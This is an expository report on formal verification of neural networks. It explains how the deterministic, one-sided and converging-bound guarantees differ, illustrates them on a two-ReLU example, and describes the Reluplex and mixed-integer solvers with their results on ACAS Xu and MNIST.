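# Deterministic, one-sided and converging-bound guarantees in neural network verification

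## What a neural network verifier is asked

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a neural network meets a requirement on every input in a given set, not just those tested. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numerical settings, which are tuned during training until the function does well on example data. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so people can't check them by reading. A verifier is a program that takes the trained network and a stated requirement, then searches for a proof that the requirement always holds or an input that violates it. Depending on the method, it returns a definite yes or no, an upper or lower bound on the relevant quantity, or a pair of bounds that converge on that quantity.

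The requirement has to be expressible in mathematics. For ordinary software, a proof of correctness can show that a program computes exactly the function its designers intended. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that this goal is unrealistic for a network that recognises cats, since no one can define a picture of a cat mathematically. Verifiers therefore work with narrower requirements, which link a set of inputs to a condition on the outputs.

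### The network

Most of the networks that verifiers handle are feed-forward: the input passes through a fixed sequence of layers and never loops back. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the step from one layer to the next as

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i).

Here z_{i−1} is the list of numbers output by the previous layer, W_i is a table of weights and b_i is a list of constants called biases. The expression in brackets is an affine step, in which each neuron (each position in the new list) takes a weighted sum of the old numbers and adds its bias. The function σ then acts on each result separately. In most verified networks σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The last layer usually omits σ.

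ReLUs make a network piecewise linear. Without them, its affine steps would collapse into a single affine step. The network behaves as one affine function as long as no ReLU switches between passing its input on and returning zero, and its slope can change where a ReLU switches. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n on-off combinations, each with its own affine function, and a verifier has to account for all the combinations that can occur.

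A classifier is a network that assigns a label to each input. It has one output per label and returns the label with the largest output.

### The region, the score and the threshold

In the formulation of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the verifier has to decide whether, for every input x, a precondition on x implies a postcondition on the network's output. The precondition picks out the input region, the set of inputs over which the property must hold. The postcondition can take many forms, but most of the useful ones come down to a single number that must stay under a limit. Call that number, computed from the network's output, the score g(x), and call the limit the threshold c. The property is then:

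g(x) < c for every x in the input region.

On a bounded region that includes its own edges, g has a largest value, called the true maximum, assuming exact arithmetic. The property holds if the true maximum is below c and fails otherwise, so a question about infinitely many inputs becomes a question about one number, which is not known in advance.

One of the oldest examples comes from aviation. A network in a collision-avoidance system takes as input the distance to another aircraft, the speeds of the two and the angles between them. It assigns a score to each possible manoeuvre and selects the one with the lowest score. Albarghouthi describes a property that the score for doing nothing should be below 1500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the system's own aircraft is fast. The region is the set of sensor readings that meet these conditions, and the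 property already specifies the score and threshold.

The standard case is the robustness of an image classifier, meaning that small changes to an image should not change its label. Each image in MNIST, a common collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels (28 by 28), each a number from 0 for black to 1 for white. In Albarghouthi's version, the region contains every image in which each pixel differs by at most 0.1 from the same pixel in the original. Other measures of distance, such as the sum of all the pixel changes, give regions of other shapes. Liu and colleagues note that the largest pixel change and the sum are common measures because they lead to linear constraints, which are easier to work with.

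To turn robustness into a score, suppose the network labels the original image a 7. For each of the nine other digits, subtract the output for 7 from the output for that digit, and let g be the largest of the nine differences. The label stays 7 as long as g is negative, so the threshold is 0. Since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, the score g is itself the output of a slightly larger ReLU network. Some authors reverse the sign. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) subtract the other outputs from the output for the right label and require that no difference fall below zero. The two versions differ only on ties, which the second allows.

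A robustness property applies only to one image and slightly altered copies of it. It can hold even if the network misclassifies that image. For example, a network that classifies a 7 as a 1 is still robust around that image if it also classifies every slightly altered copy as a 1.

### Why tests do not settle the question

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs and count the mistakes. One mistake inside the region refutes the property, but no number of successes proves it while some inputs remain untested, because those inputs might behave differently. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software testing in 1972. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on his remark, notes an exception: if a function has only finitely many possible inputs, a tester can try them all. This is impractical for images, because testing even just the darkest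 and lightest permitted settings of each of the 784 pixels would require 2^784 images, or about 10^236.

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, gives reason to doubt that a network that passes a large random sample is unlikely to fail nearby. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), which drew attention to the problem, conjectured that accurate networks have such failures because the bad inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet they lie close to virtually every image in it. If this is right, accuracy on a test set is poor evidence of robustness, even around the images in the set.

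Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that testing needs less computation than verification and so works on larger networks, but it doesn't give provable guarantees.

### The verdicts

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Holds" means it has proved that g stays below c throughout the region. "Violated" means the property fails, and a verifier normally backs this verdict with a counterexample, an input x in the region with g(x) at or above c. "Unknown" means the verifier reached no conclusion, perhaps because its estimate of the maximum of g was too rough.

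*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for these tools, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores zero if it runs out of time or answers "unknown". The organisers do not know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, and the organisers run the network on its counterexample to check that the violation is real. A "holds" verdict has no such quick check, because no single input can confirm it.

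These verdicts often appear in reverse in the technical literature. VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, describes the failure instead of the requirement. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as the question of whether some input satisfies a list of conditions. The user writes the conditions so that only a counterexample satisfies them, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

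A verifier is sound if it is always right when it answers "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question instead of answering "unknown". Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, because a program can be sound by always answering "unknown" and complete by always answering "holds".

Definitions of soundness and completeness vary, mainly in how they treat false reports of a violation. Liu and colleagues count them as a failure of completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts them as a failure of soundness, so a sound verifier must produce genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. Szász and colleagues require a complete verifier only to confirm every true property. They point out that a simple search for counterexamples is then complete, provided that it runs the network as deployed and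 reports "true" whenever it finds no counterexample. Such a search never rejects a true property, but it accepts a false one whenever it misses the violating input, so soundness is harder to achieve.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), for x from −1 to 1.

The first neuron applies a ReLU to x, and the second applies a ReLU to 2x − 1. The output is the first value minus the second. The ReLUs switch at x = 0 and x = 0.5, which divides the region into three intervals.

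| Input x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(2x − 1) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x |
| from 0.5 to 1 | x | 2x − 1 | 1 − x |

The score is zero up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to zero at x = 1. Its true maximum is 0.5, and it reaches that value at a single input. (Two ReLUs have four on-off combinations, but one of them never occurs here. The second ReLU is on only when x is above 0.5, and by then the first is on as well.)

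Anyone can answer the following four questions from the graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with 784 inputs, so a verifier has to answer them without it.

- Is g below 0.8 on the whole region? Yes, with 0.3 to spare.
- Is g below 0.6? Yes, with 0.1 to spare.
- Is g below 0.4? No. Every x from 0.4 to 0.6 is a counterexample.
- Is g at most 0.5? Yes, with nothing to spare. If the question were whether g is strictly below 0.5, the answer would be no, because of the one input x = 0.5.

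A verifier has to be more exact when the threshold is closer to the true maximum. The third question also shows how testing can mislead. Seven evenly spaced inputs, −1, −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, give scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which are all below 0.4 even though the property is false.

### Floating-point numbers

The calculations above use real numbers, which can have any number of digits. Computers mostly run networks on floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the documentation for a software library used to build and run networks, gives the precision as about 7 decimal digits for single precision (32 bits) and about 16 for double precision (64 bits). When a number does not fit, the computer rounds it, usually to the nearest number that does. For example,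 0.5 fits exactly in binary but 0.4 does not, and the closest single-precision number is about 0.400000006. The computer also rounds after each operation, so a long calculation collects many small errors. A white paper by NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors, gives a case in which multiplying, rounding, adding and rounding again returns 0, while a combined instruction that rounds only once returns the exact answer, 2^−46. Both results comply with the international standard for floating-point arithmetic.

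Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the operations. Szász and colleagues use the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. Single precision holds 24 binary digits, so just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers. The first sum, 16,777,217, falls halfway between two of these, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0. Double precision gives 1 because it has more digits, and single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts before adding the 1. A network layer computes long sums like this one, and different hardware may add the terms in different orders. PyTorch therefore warns that a CPU and a GPU can return different results for identical inputs.

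The real-number network, which is a mathematical function, is thus different from the running network, which is what a computer produces when it executes that function in floating point. They differ even in the number of possible input values. Between −1 and 1 there are infinitely many real numbers but only about 2.1 billion single-precision numbers, few enough for a computer to run g on every one. With a second input, there would be more than 4 × 10^18 combinations. According to Roy and colleagues, many existing verifiers reason about the real-number network, although people use the running network. The verifier is itself a program that mostly calculates in floating point, so its results can be wrong because of rounding in its own arithmetic as well as in the network.

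## Three kinds of guarantee and what each promises

Leave rounding aside for now, and suppose that the network and the verifier both calculate with real numbers. Verifiers still differ in how much their answers prove. Huang and colleagues made this difference the basis of a classification in their survey, which they published in 2018 and revised in 2020. They distinguish four guarantees:

- A deterministic guarantee states exactly whether the property holds.
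- A one-sided guarantee gives either a lower or an upper bound on some quantity. The property holds if the bound is good enough.
- A guarantee with converging bounds gives a lower and an upper bound, which the method can keep improving until they meet.
- A statistical guarantee gives a probability that the property holds.

All the guarantees except the statistical one require a mathematical proof. Elsewhere in the survey, the other three are called Boolean, approximate and "anytime" approximate. "Anytime" means the user can stop the method at any moment and still have valid bounds.

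The deterministic class contains methods that turn the network and the property into constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying them all or shows that none exist. Examples are Reluplex and Planet, two solvers built for neural networks, and several encodings for general-purpose solvers. Huang and colleagues also include a branch-and-bound algorithm, which splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one. Their one-sided class includes interval analysis and abstract interpretation, which carry ranges or simple shapes through the network layer by layer, and convex optimisation, which solves an easier version of the problem. The converging class consists of a layer-by-layer search, a method that treats the search for the nearest adversarial example as a two-player game, and global optimisation based on a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input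 changes.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues repeat the four classes with nearly the same members. The two papers share an author, Xiaowei Huang, so the later one is not independent support for the scheme. Other researchers more often sort verifiers by soundness and completeness. Szász and colleagues cite the survey's scheme as one of several ways to classify methods, but they consider soundness and completeness the most important distinction for safety.

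Statistical methods run the network on random samples and draw a conclusion that has a small chance of being wrong. A fixed network either has a property or lacks it, so the probability describes the sampling. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, requires a probabilistic verifier to reject a non-robust input with a set probability, such as 99.9%. One statistical method, CLEVER, estimates the network's maximum slope from a sample of its slopes. Huang and colleagues relay Ian Goodfellow's objection that CLEVER only approximates a lower bound on robustness, so its results may be unsound. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), statistical guarantees are also hard to combine with traditional verification in a larger system, because the network may still make rare mistakes. A guarantee can also concern a probability without being statistical.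 *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a random input leads to an unsafe output.

### The logical form of each guarantee

Write M for the true maximum of g, so that the property is M < c.

A deterministic method returns "holds" if and only if M < c, and "violated" if and only if M ≥ c. Neither verdict gives the margin between M and c. For example, the small network from the previous section, g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), has a true maximum of 0.5, and a deterministic method returns "holds" for both 0.6 and 0.8 as thresholds. A "violated" verdict also doesn't show whether one input fails or most of them do. If the user stops the method before it returns a verdict, they can't conclude anything about whether M < c.

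A one-sided method returns a number U with U ≥ M. If U < c, then M ≤ U < c and the property holds. If U ≥ c, the user knows only that no input scores above U. M may be on either side of c, so the property may be true or false.

Suppose a one-sided method returns U = 0.75 for the small network. This proves that g stays below 0.8, but it doesn't settle whether g stays below 0.6 (it does) or below 0.4 (it doesn't). A user also can't tell from U alone that it is 0.25 too high. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) raises a related objection to several earlier methods, that nobody could predict how tight their bounds would be before running them.

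Users need to know what a tool's negative answer means. In the definitions Li and colleagues use, a verifier outputs only true or false, and false means "not verified". From a one-sided method, false can mean either that the network is not robust or that the bound was too loose to show that it is, so the answer is not a counterexample.

One-sided guarantees also exist in the other direction. A lower bound L ≤ M proves a violation if L ≥ c and proves nothing if L < c. Running the network on an input x gives such a bound, since g(x) ≤ M, so an ordinary test is a one-sided guarantee of this kind. Li and colleagues describe attacks on a network and verification as approaching the same value from two sides.

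A converging method returns a sequence of pairs L_k and U_k such that

L_k ≤ M ≤ U_k for every step k, and U_k − L_k shrinks to zero as k grows.

After each step, the user can compare the pair with the threshold:

- If U_k < c, the property holds.
- If L_k ≥ c, the property fails.
- If L_k < c ≤ U_k, the question is still open, and the method continues.

If time runs out before the question is settled, the user still knows that the true maximum M lies between L_k and U_k. For example, if the bounds are 0.45 and 0.58, the user knows M to within 0.13.

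L_k has to be a lower bound on the largest value of g, not just on all its values. The small network's scores run from 0 to 0.5, so no valid range for its outputs can be narrower than that. A method that bounds only the output range of the whole region therefore needs another step, for example testing particular inputs or splitting the region, to raise the lower bound towards M.

The table shows the answers for the small network. The one-sided method returns 0.75, and the user stopped the converging method when its bounds were 0.45 and 0.58.

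| Question | Deterministic | One-sided | Converging, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is g below 0.8? | holds | holds | holds |
| Is g below 0.6? | holds | unknown | holds |
| Is g below 0.4? | violated | unknown | violated |
| Is g below 0.5? | violated | unknown | unknown |

### When converging bounds settle the question

If the user lets a converging method run on, it settles every question in finite time unless M equals c exactly.

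Suppose that M is below c, and let d = c − M. Once the gap between the bounds is smaller than d,

U_k < L_k + d ≤ M + d = c,

so the property holds by the rule above. Now suppose that M is above c, and let d = M − c. Once the gap is smaller than d,

L_k > U_k − d ≥ M − d = c,

so the property fails. In both cases d is positive, and a gap that shrinks to zero falls below any positive number after finitely many steps. For the small network and the threshold 0.8, a gap below 0.3 is always enough. For 0.6 it has to be below 0.1. The user does not know d beforehand, since it depends on M, so the argument gives no limit on the running time.

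If M = c, then U_k can never fall below c, so the method can finish only if L_k reaches c exactly. For example, with the threshold 0.5, a method that runs the small network on x = 0.5 gets a score of 0.5 and reports a violation, but one that tries only other inputs gets closer and closer to 0.5 without finishing. If the property instead allows equality, the proof needs an upper bound of exactly 0.5.

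Boetius and colleagues assume that M does not equal c when they prove that their algorithm is complete. They consider the assumption mild because the user can make the requirement slightly stricter, by choosing a small positive ε and checking whether the score g stays below c − ε. If M equals c, the stricter property fails by a margin of ε, and a converging method can detect this in finite time. A result of "holds" still proves the original property, but "violated" no longer refutes it, because M may lie between c − ε and c. The method may also run forever if M equals c − ε.

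### How the classes compare with sound and complete

The table compares the four guarantees with soundness (no false "holds") and completeness (a verdict on every question, given enough time).

| Guarantee | Sound | Complete | When the user gets no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | yes | yes | the method stops before it finishes |
| One-sided (upper bound) | yes | usually not | U ≥ c |
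| Converging | yes, at every step | yes, except possibly when M = c | the method stops while L_k < c ≤ U_k |
| Statistical | only with a stated probability | usually not | depends on the method |

The one-sided row includes "usually" because Li and colleagues write that exact solutions give complete verification and conservative bounds usually give incomplete verification. A conservative bound can be exact. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain in *When to Trust AI* (2023) that the common linear relaxation approximates only the ReLUs that can switch within the region. If none can switch, the relaxation introduces no approximation error.

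The one-sided row also depends on the method answering "unknown" when U ≥ c. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai et al., 2022) describes soundness as the absence of missed violations and completeness as the absence of false alarms. A tool that reported "unsafe" whenever U ≥ c would still be sound in this sense, despite its false alarms. Boetius and colleagues count false alarms against soundness, so the same tool would be unsound by their definition.

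Meng and colleagues add to soundness and completeness the practical requirement that a verifier finish in a reasonable time, and observe that verifiers usually give up one of the three. Early methods often kept soundness and completeness but could take too long, and deterministic methods make the same tradeoff. Many later methods gave up completeness, as one-sided methods do. With converging methods, the user can wait for a verdict or stop and accept an interval.

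Researchers disagree about where converging methods belong. Kwiatkowska and Zhang classify the game-based method as incomplete, while Huang and colleagues list it as converging. The method replaces the continuous input region with a finite grid and computes bounds with a known maximum error. On a fixed grid that error may not be zero, so a threshold that falls within it stays undecided unless the user refines the grid. The disagreement may arise because "converging" describes how the method behaves as the grid gets finer, while "incomplete" describes a single run.

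### Two confusions

Huang and colleagues chose the name "deterministic" because constraint solvers usually return a definite answer, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The algorithm itself can still use randomness. A solver could choose at random which case to examine next and still reach an exact verdict, as long as it covered every case. The game-based method also searches partly at random, using Monte Carlo tree search to find adversarial examples. Each one it finds is a genuine failure, so the resulting bound is certain rather than statistical.

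Other authors use "deterministic" more broadly. Li and colleagues use it to mean the opposite of "probabilistic", so their survey classes interval analysis as deterministic, whereas Huang and colleagues class it as one-sided. Bensalem and colleagues use the word in two ways within one paper. When they list verification methods, a deterministic guarantee is a solver's definite answer. Elsewhere it is a guarantee that a system never fails, which they call infeasible in practice because the system's surroundings are uncertain. A solver's definite answer about a single image is far from a guarantee that the system never fails.

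The direction of a bound is also easy to misread. Many robustness papers report a lower bound, often on the safe radius, which is the distance from an input to the nearest input that violates the property. A lower bound on this radius is the same kind of guarantee as the upper bound U on g. An early version of the survey by Huang and colleagues described the whole one-sided class as methods that compute a lower bound, and a later version changed this to "an approximate bound".

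In the same small network, with a threshold of 0.4, the score first reaches the threshold at x = 0.4 as the input moves outwards from x = 0, so the safe radius around 0 is 0.4. Suppose a verifier uses only the facts that g(0) = 0 and that g never changes by more than twice the change in its input. Within a distance r of 0, the score is then at most 2r. This upper bound is below 0.4 whenever r is below 0.2, so the safe radius is at least 0.2. Both bounds come from the same inequality and err on the safe side, because the bound on the score is too high and the bound on the radius is too low. A counterexample instead gives a lower bound on the maximum score and an upper bound on the safe radius. The input x = 0.45 scores 0.45, so the maximum is at least 0.45 on any region that contains this input, and the safe radius is at most 0.45.

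### Does the classification mix two questions?

The scheme arguably sorts some methods by the form of their answer, a verdict or a value, and others by how they find it. Huang and colleagues define a deterministic guarantee by its answer but then describe the class by its technique, which is to translate the problem into constraints for a solver. They note that one-sided and converging methods compute values, but solvers can do so too. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* states that solvers are guaranteed to find the exact optimum for piecewise linear networks, though this may take exponential time. Sherlock, a tool in the deterministic class, uses a solver to calculate the range of a network's outputs.

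Some of the survey's other placements are just as awkward. The branch-and-bound algorithm is in the deterministic class, although it works by computing upper and lower bounds. The layer-by-layer search is in the converging class, although it relies on a constraint solver and its main guarantee, that it will find a misclassification if one exists, resembles a verdict.

The objection is right about these placements, but it does not affect the logical forms, which are defined without reference to technique. The survey's summary table lists the guarantee and the algorithm in separate columns, and Meng and colleagues go further by classifying how a method restates the problem separately from how it solves the restated problem. A method can then have any guarantee that its answers support.

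The difference between a verdict and a value also matters less than it seems, because a user can turn one into the other. Comparing converging bounds with c gives a deterministic verdict, except possibly when M = c. A user can also get converging bounds by running a deterministic method repeatedly. Suppose the user knows that the small network's maximum lies between 0 and 1, and checks whether g stays below 0.5. The method returns "violated", so the maximum is between 0.5 and 1. The user then checks whether g stays below 0.75, and the method returns "holds", which leaves 0.5 to 0.75. Each check halves the interval, and after ten its width is less than 0.001.

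A fixed one-sided bound allows no such conversion. If the method returns U = 0.75 whatever the threshold, testing other thresholds proves only that g never exceeds 0.75. To learn more, the user needs a tighter bound or an input with a high score.

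## Deterministic guarantees from constraint solvers

Constraint solvers work with equations and inequalities instead of individual inputs. The user writes down the conditions that define a counterexample: its input lies in the region, each neuron has the value the network gives it, and the score reaches the threshold. The solver then looks for values that satisfy all of them. If it finds some, they include a counterexample, so the verdict is "violated". If it shows that no such values exist, the property holds.

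For the small network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), write p for the input to the second ReLU, and h₁ and h₂ for the outputs of the two ReLUs. The list is:

- the region: −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- the network: p = 2x − 1, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(p), g = h₁ − h₂
- the negated property: g ≥ c

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs, and linear programming solvers handle many linear constraints quickly. Each ReLU has two linear cases, on (input at least zero, output equal to the input) and off (input at most zero, output zero). A solver could fix every ReLU on or off and check each combination as a separate linear problem, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Satisfiability modulo theories and mixed-integer programming are the two main ways to avoid checking most of them.

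### Reluplex

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a program that makes logical choices, such as which ReLUs are on, with one that checks whether the resulting linear constraints are consistent. Albarghouthi explains that the standard combination scales badly for neural networks because each ReLU is encoded as a choice between two cases, so the first program may try every combination and call the second each time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) moved the ReLUs into the second program and delayed choosing between their cases for as long as possible.

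The linear part is the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s. It keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, along with a set of equations. Some variables are free to change, and the equations determine the rest. When a free variable is out of bounds, simplex moves it back. When a dependent variable is out of bounds, simplex first rewrites the equations so that this variable becomes free and another becomes dependent, a step called a pivot. If no free variable can move in a direction that helps, the constraints have no solution.

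Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU constraint, output = max(0, input). Once every variable is within its bounds, it looks for a violated ReLU constraint and changes one of the two variables. This may push other variables out of bounds, which simplex then corrects. The search succeeds when all variables are within their bounds and all ReLU constraints are satisfied.

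Take the question of whether g stays below 0.4 on the small network. Reluplex could proceed as follows:

1. It starts with x, h₁ and h₂ at zero, which makes p = −1 and g = 0. The negated property requires g ≥ 0.4, so g is out of bounds.
2. It rewrites g = h₁ − h₂ as h₁ = g + h₂ and raises g to 0.4, which makes h₁ = 0.4.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.4. Reluplex repairs it by setting x to 0.4, which makes p = −0.2.
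4. The second ReLU has input −0.2 and output 0, which is correct. Everything holds, so x = 0.4 is a counterexample.

Reluplex never had to decide whether either ReLU was on or off. With the threshold 0.6, this approach fails. The same steps lead to x = 0.6 and p = 0.2, so h₂ has to rise to 0.2. Since h₁ = g + h₂, this raises h₁ to 0.8. Then x has to rise to 0.8 too, which makes p = 0.6. Each repair makes another one necessary, until x leaves the region. Katz and colleagues therefore counted the repairs to each ReLU and split it into its on and off cases when the count reached five, a number they chose by experiment.

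If Reluplex splits the second ReLU, h₁ = g + h₂ is at least 0.6 in both cases. A ReLU with a positive output must be on, so h₁ = x.

- If the second ReLU is off, then x ≤ 0.5 and h₂ = 0. But then x = h₁ ≥ 0.6, which is a contradiction.
- If it is on, then x ≥ 0.5 and g = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. But g ≥ 0.6 requires x ≤ 0.4, which is also a contradiction.

Neither case has a solution, so g stays below 0.6. Only one of the two ReLUs had to be split, because the bounds fixed the other. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex split about 10% of a network's ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the eighth nested split exposes a conflict that the fifth created, Reluplex can undo the later splits immediately instead of exploring their remaining cases.

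According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex, with its own linear programming engine instead of the modified open-source solver that Reluplex used. It can also record proofs for a separate program to check. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to handle convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition.

### The first aircraft results

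Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers had tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together took less than 3 megabytes. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Earlier verifiers had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

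General-purpose solvers did poorly on these networks. Each solver had up to four hours for each of eight simple queries, all of which had solutions. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each.

The researchers then checked ten properties that mattered for the aircraft. One was the property described earlier, that the score for doing nothing stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total, an average of 2 hours 40 minutes each, and about 1.5 million splits. Reluplex proved two properties about an aircraft directly ahead more easily, each for 42 networks, taking about 8 hours in total for one property and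 3.5 hours for the other. Checking one property of a single network took 50 hours, and another such check never finished.

Two of the properties failed. One required that doing nothing never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is far away, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The other failure was a real fault. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. A solver only checks the property as written, so people still had to work out which violation mattered.

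The running time depended heavily on the size of the region. For one test input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing the input values by up to 0.01 each could not change the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about 4 hours.

These 2017 results showed that a solver could settle questions about networks built for a real task, though the times are a poor guide to the speed of current tools. For every property, the average depth of nested splits was at most 69, far below the 300 ReLUs.

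### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program has linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU, the user adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Let p be the ReLU's input, h its output, and M a constant large enough that p always lies between −M and M. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ p
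- h ≤ M·a
- h ≤ p + M·(1 − a)

The constant M makes either the third or the fourth inequality redundant, depending on the value of a. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second then requires p ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ p + M, which excludes nothing because p is at least −M. If a = 1, the fourth becomes h ≤ p, so h = p, and the first then requires p ≥ 0. The third becomes h ≤ M, which excludes nothing.

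Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace M with separate bounds for each neuron. If p lies between l and u, the last two inequalities become h ≤ u·a and h ≤ p − l·(1 − a). In the small network the first ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1 and the second's from −3 to 1, which gives:

- h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ a₁, h₁ ≤ x + (1 − a₁)
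- h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 2x − 1, h₂ ≤ a₂, h₂ ≤ 2x − 1 + 3(1 − a₂)
- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with a₁ and a₂ each 0 or 1

The user could add g ≥ c and ask whether a solution exists, as with Reluplex. A mixed-integer solver can also maximise g = h₁ − h₂ directly, which answers the question for every threshold at once. Fixing a₁ and a₂ leaves a simple problem in each case:

| a₁ | a₂ | What the constraints allow | Largest g |
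|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x from −1 to 0, with g = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | x from 0 to 0.5, with g = x | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | x from 0.5 to 1, with g = 1 − x | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | nothing, since x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5 | none |

The solver returns 0.5, at x = 0.5, and this settles all four questions from the beginning of the report.

The solver starts with a relaxation in which a₁ and a₂ can be any number from 0 to 1. The maximum of the relaxation is 0.75, at x = 0.5 with a₁ = 0.75. Because a₁ is fractional, the solver splits on it. With a₁ = 0, the score can't exceed 0. With a₁ = 1, the maximum is 0.5, at a point where a₂ = 0 is allowed, so the real network reaches this value. The solver can therefore stop after three linear programs, without going through the whole table.

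### Why tight bounds matter

The solver reaches the same final answer with any valid bounds on p, but looser bounds put the relaxation's maximum further from that answer. In the small network, bounds of −10 and 10 on both ReLUs raise this maximum from 0.75 to 5.25, and bounds of −100 and 100 raise it to 50.25. One split is still enough to solve this example. In a large network, a loose relaxation rarely lets the solver rule out a branch early, so it has to search many more branches.

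Tight bounds can also remove the need for a 0-or-1 variable. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always on, and if u is at most zero, it is always off. Loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones, so more of the later ReLUs look undecided than really are.

Good bounds take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues compute them in stages in their tool, MIPVerify. It starts with interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose. Only if a ReLU's range still includes both signs does it solve linear programs to narrow the range. To measure how much each choice contributed, they removed one at a time and checked an MNIST classifier for robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.1:

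| Version of the tool | Mean time per image | Mean number of search nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 3.5 seconds | 1.9 |
| Linear programs used for all bounds | 7.8 seconds | 1.9 |
| Bounds computed for all valid images, not just those near the original | 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation | 650 |
| l and u replaced by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u | 4,598 seconds | 1,279 |

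The slowdown in the last row is striking because M was still specific to each neuron, not one huge constant for the whole network. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds, but the main search time also rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

With the full version, the researchers found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others, so 4.38% is the exact share on which this classifier could fail. The best previous results were a lower bound of 4.11%, from a strong attack, and an upper bound of 5.82%, from a one-sided method. The whole test set took about 10 hours on eight processors.

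A network's difficulty for MIPVerify depended more on how many ReLUs the bounds left undecided than on how many ReLUs it had. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs, MIPVerify reached its 20-minute limit for only 0.31% of the images. On another network with just 500, it timed out so often that it could place the error only between 14.36% and 30.81%. For 372 of the images on which it timed out, a one-sided method designed for that network had already found a proof. Two other networks had the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each, but averaged 121 and 546 undecided ReLUs because their training differed. The second took 39 times as long per image, partly because the bounds also ruled out fewer wrong labels in advance.

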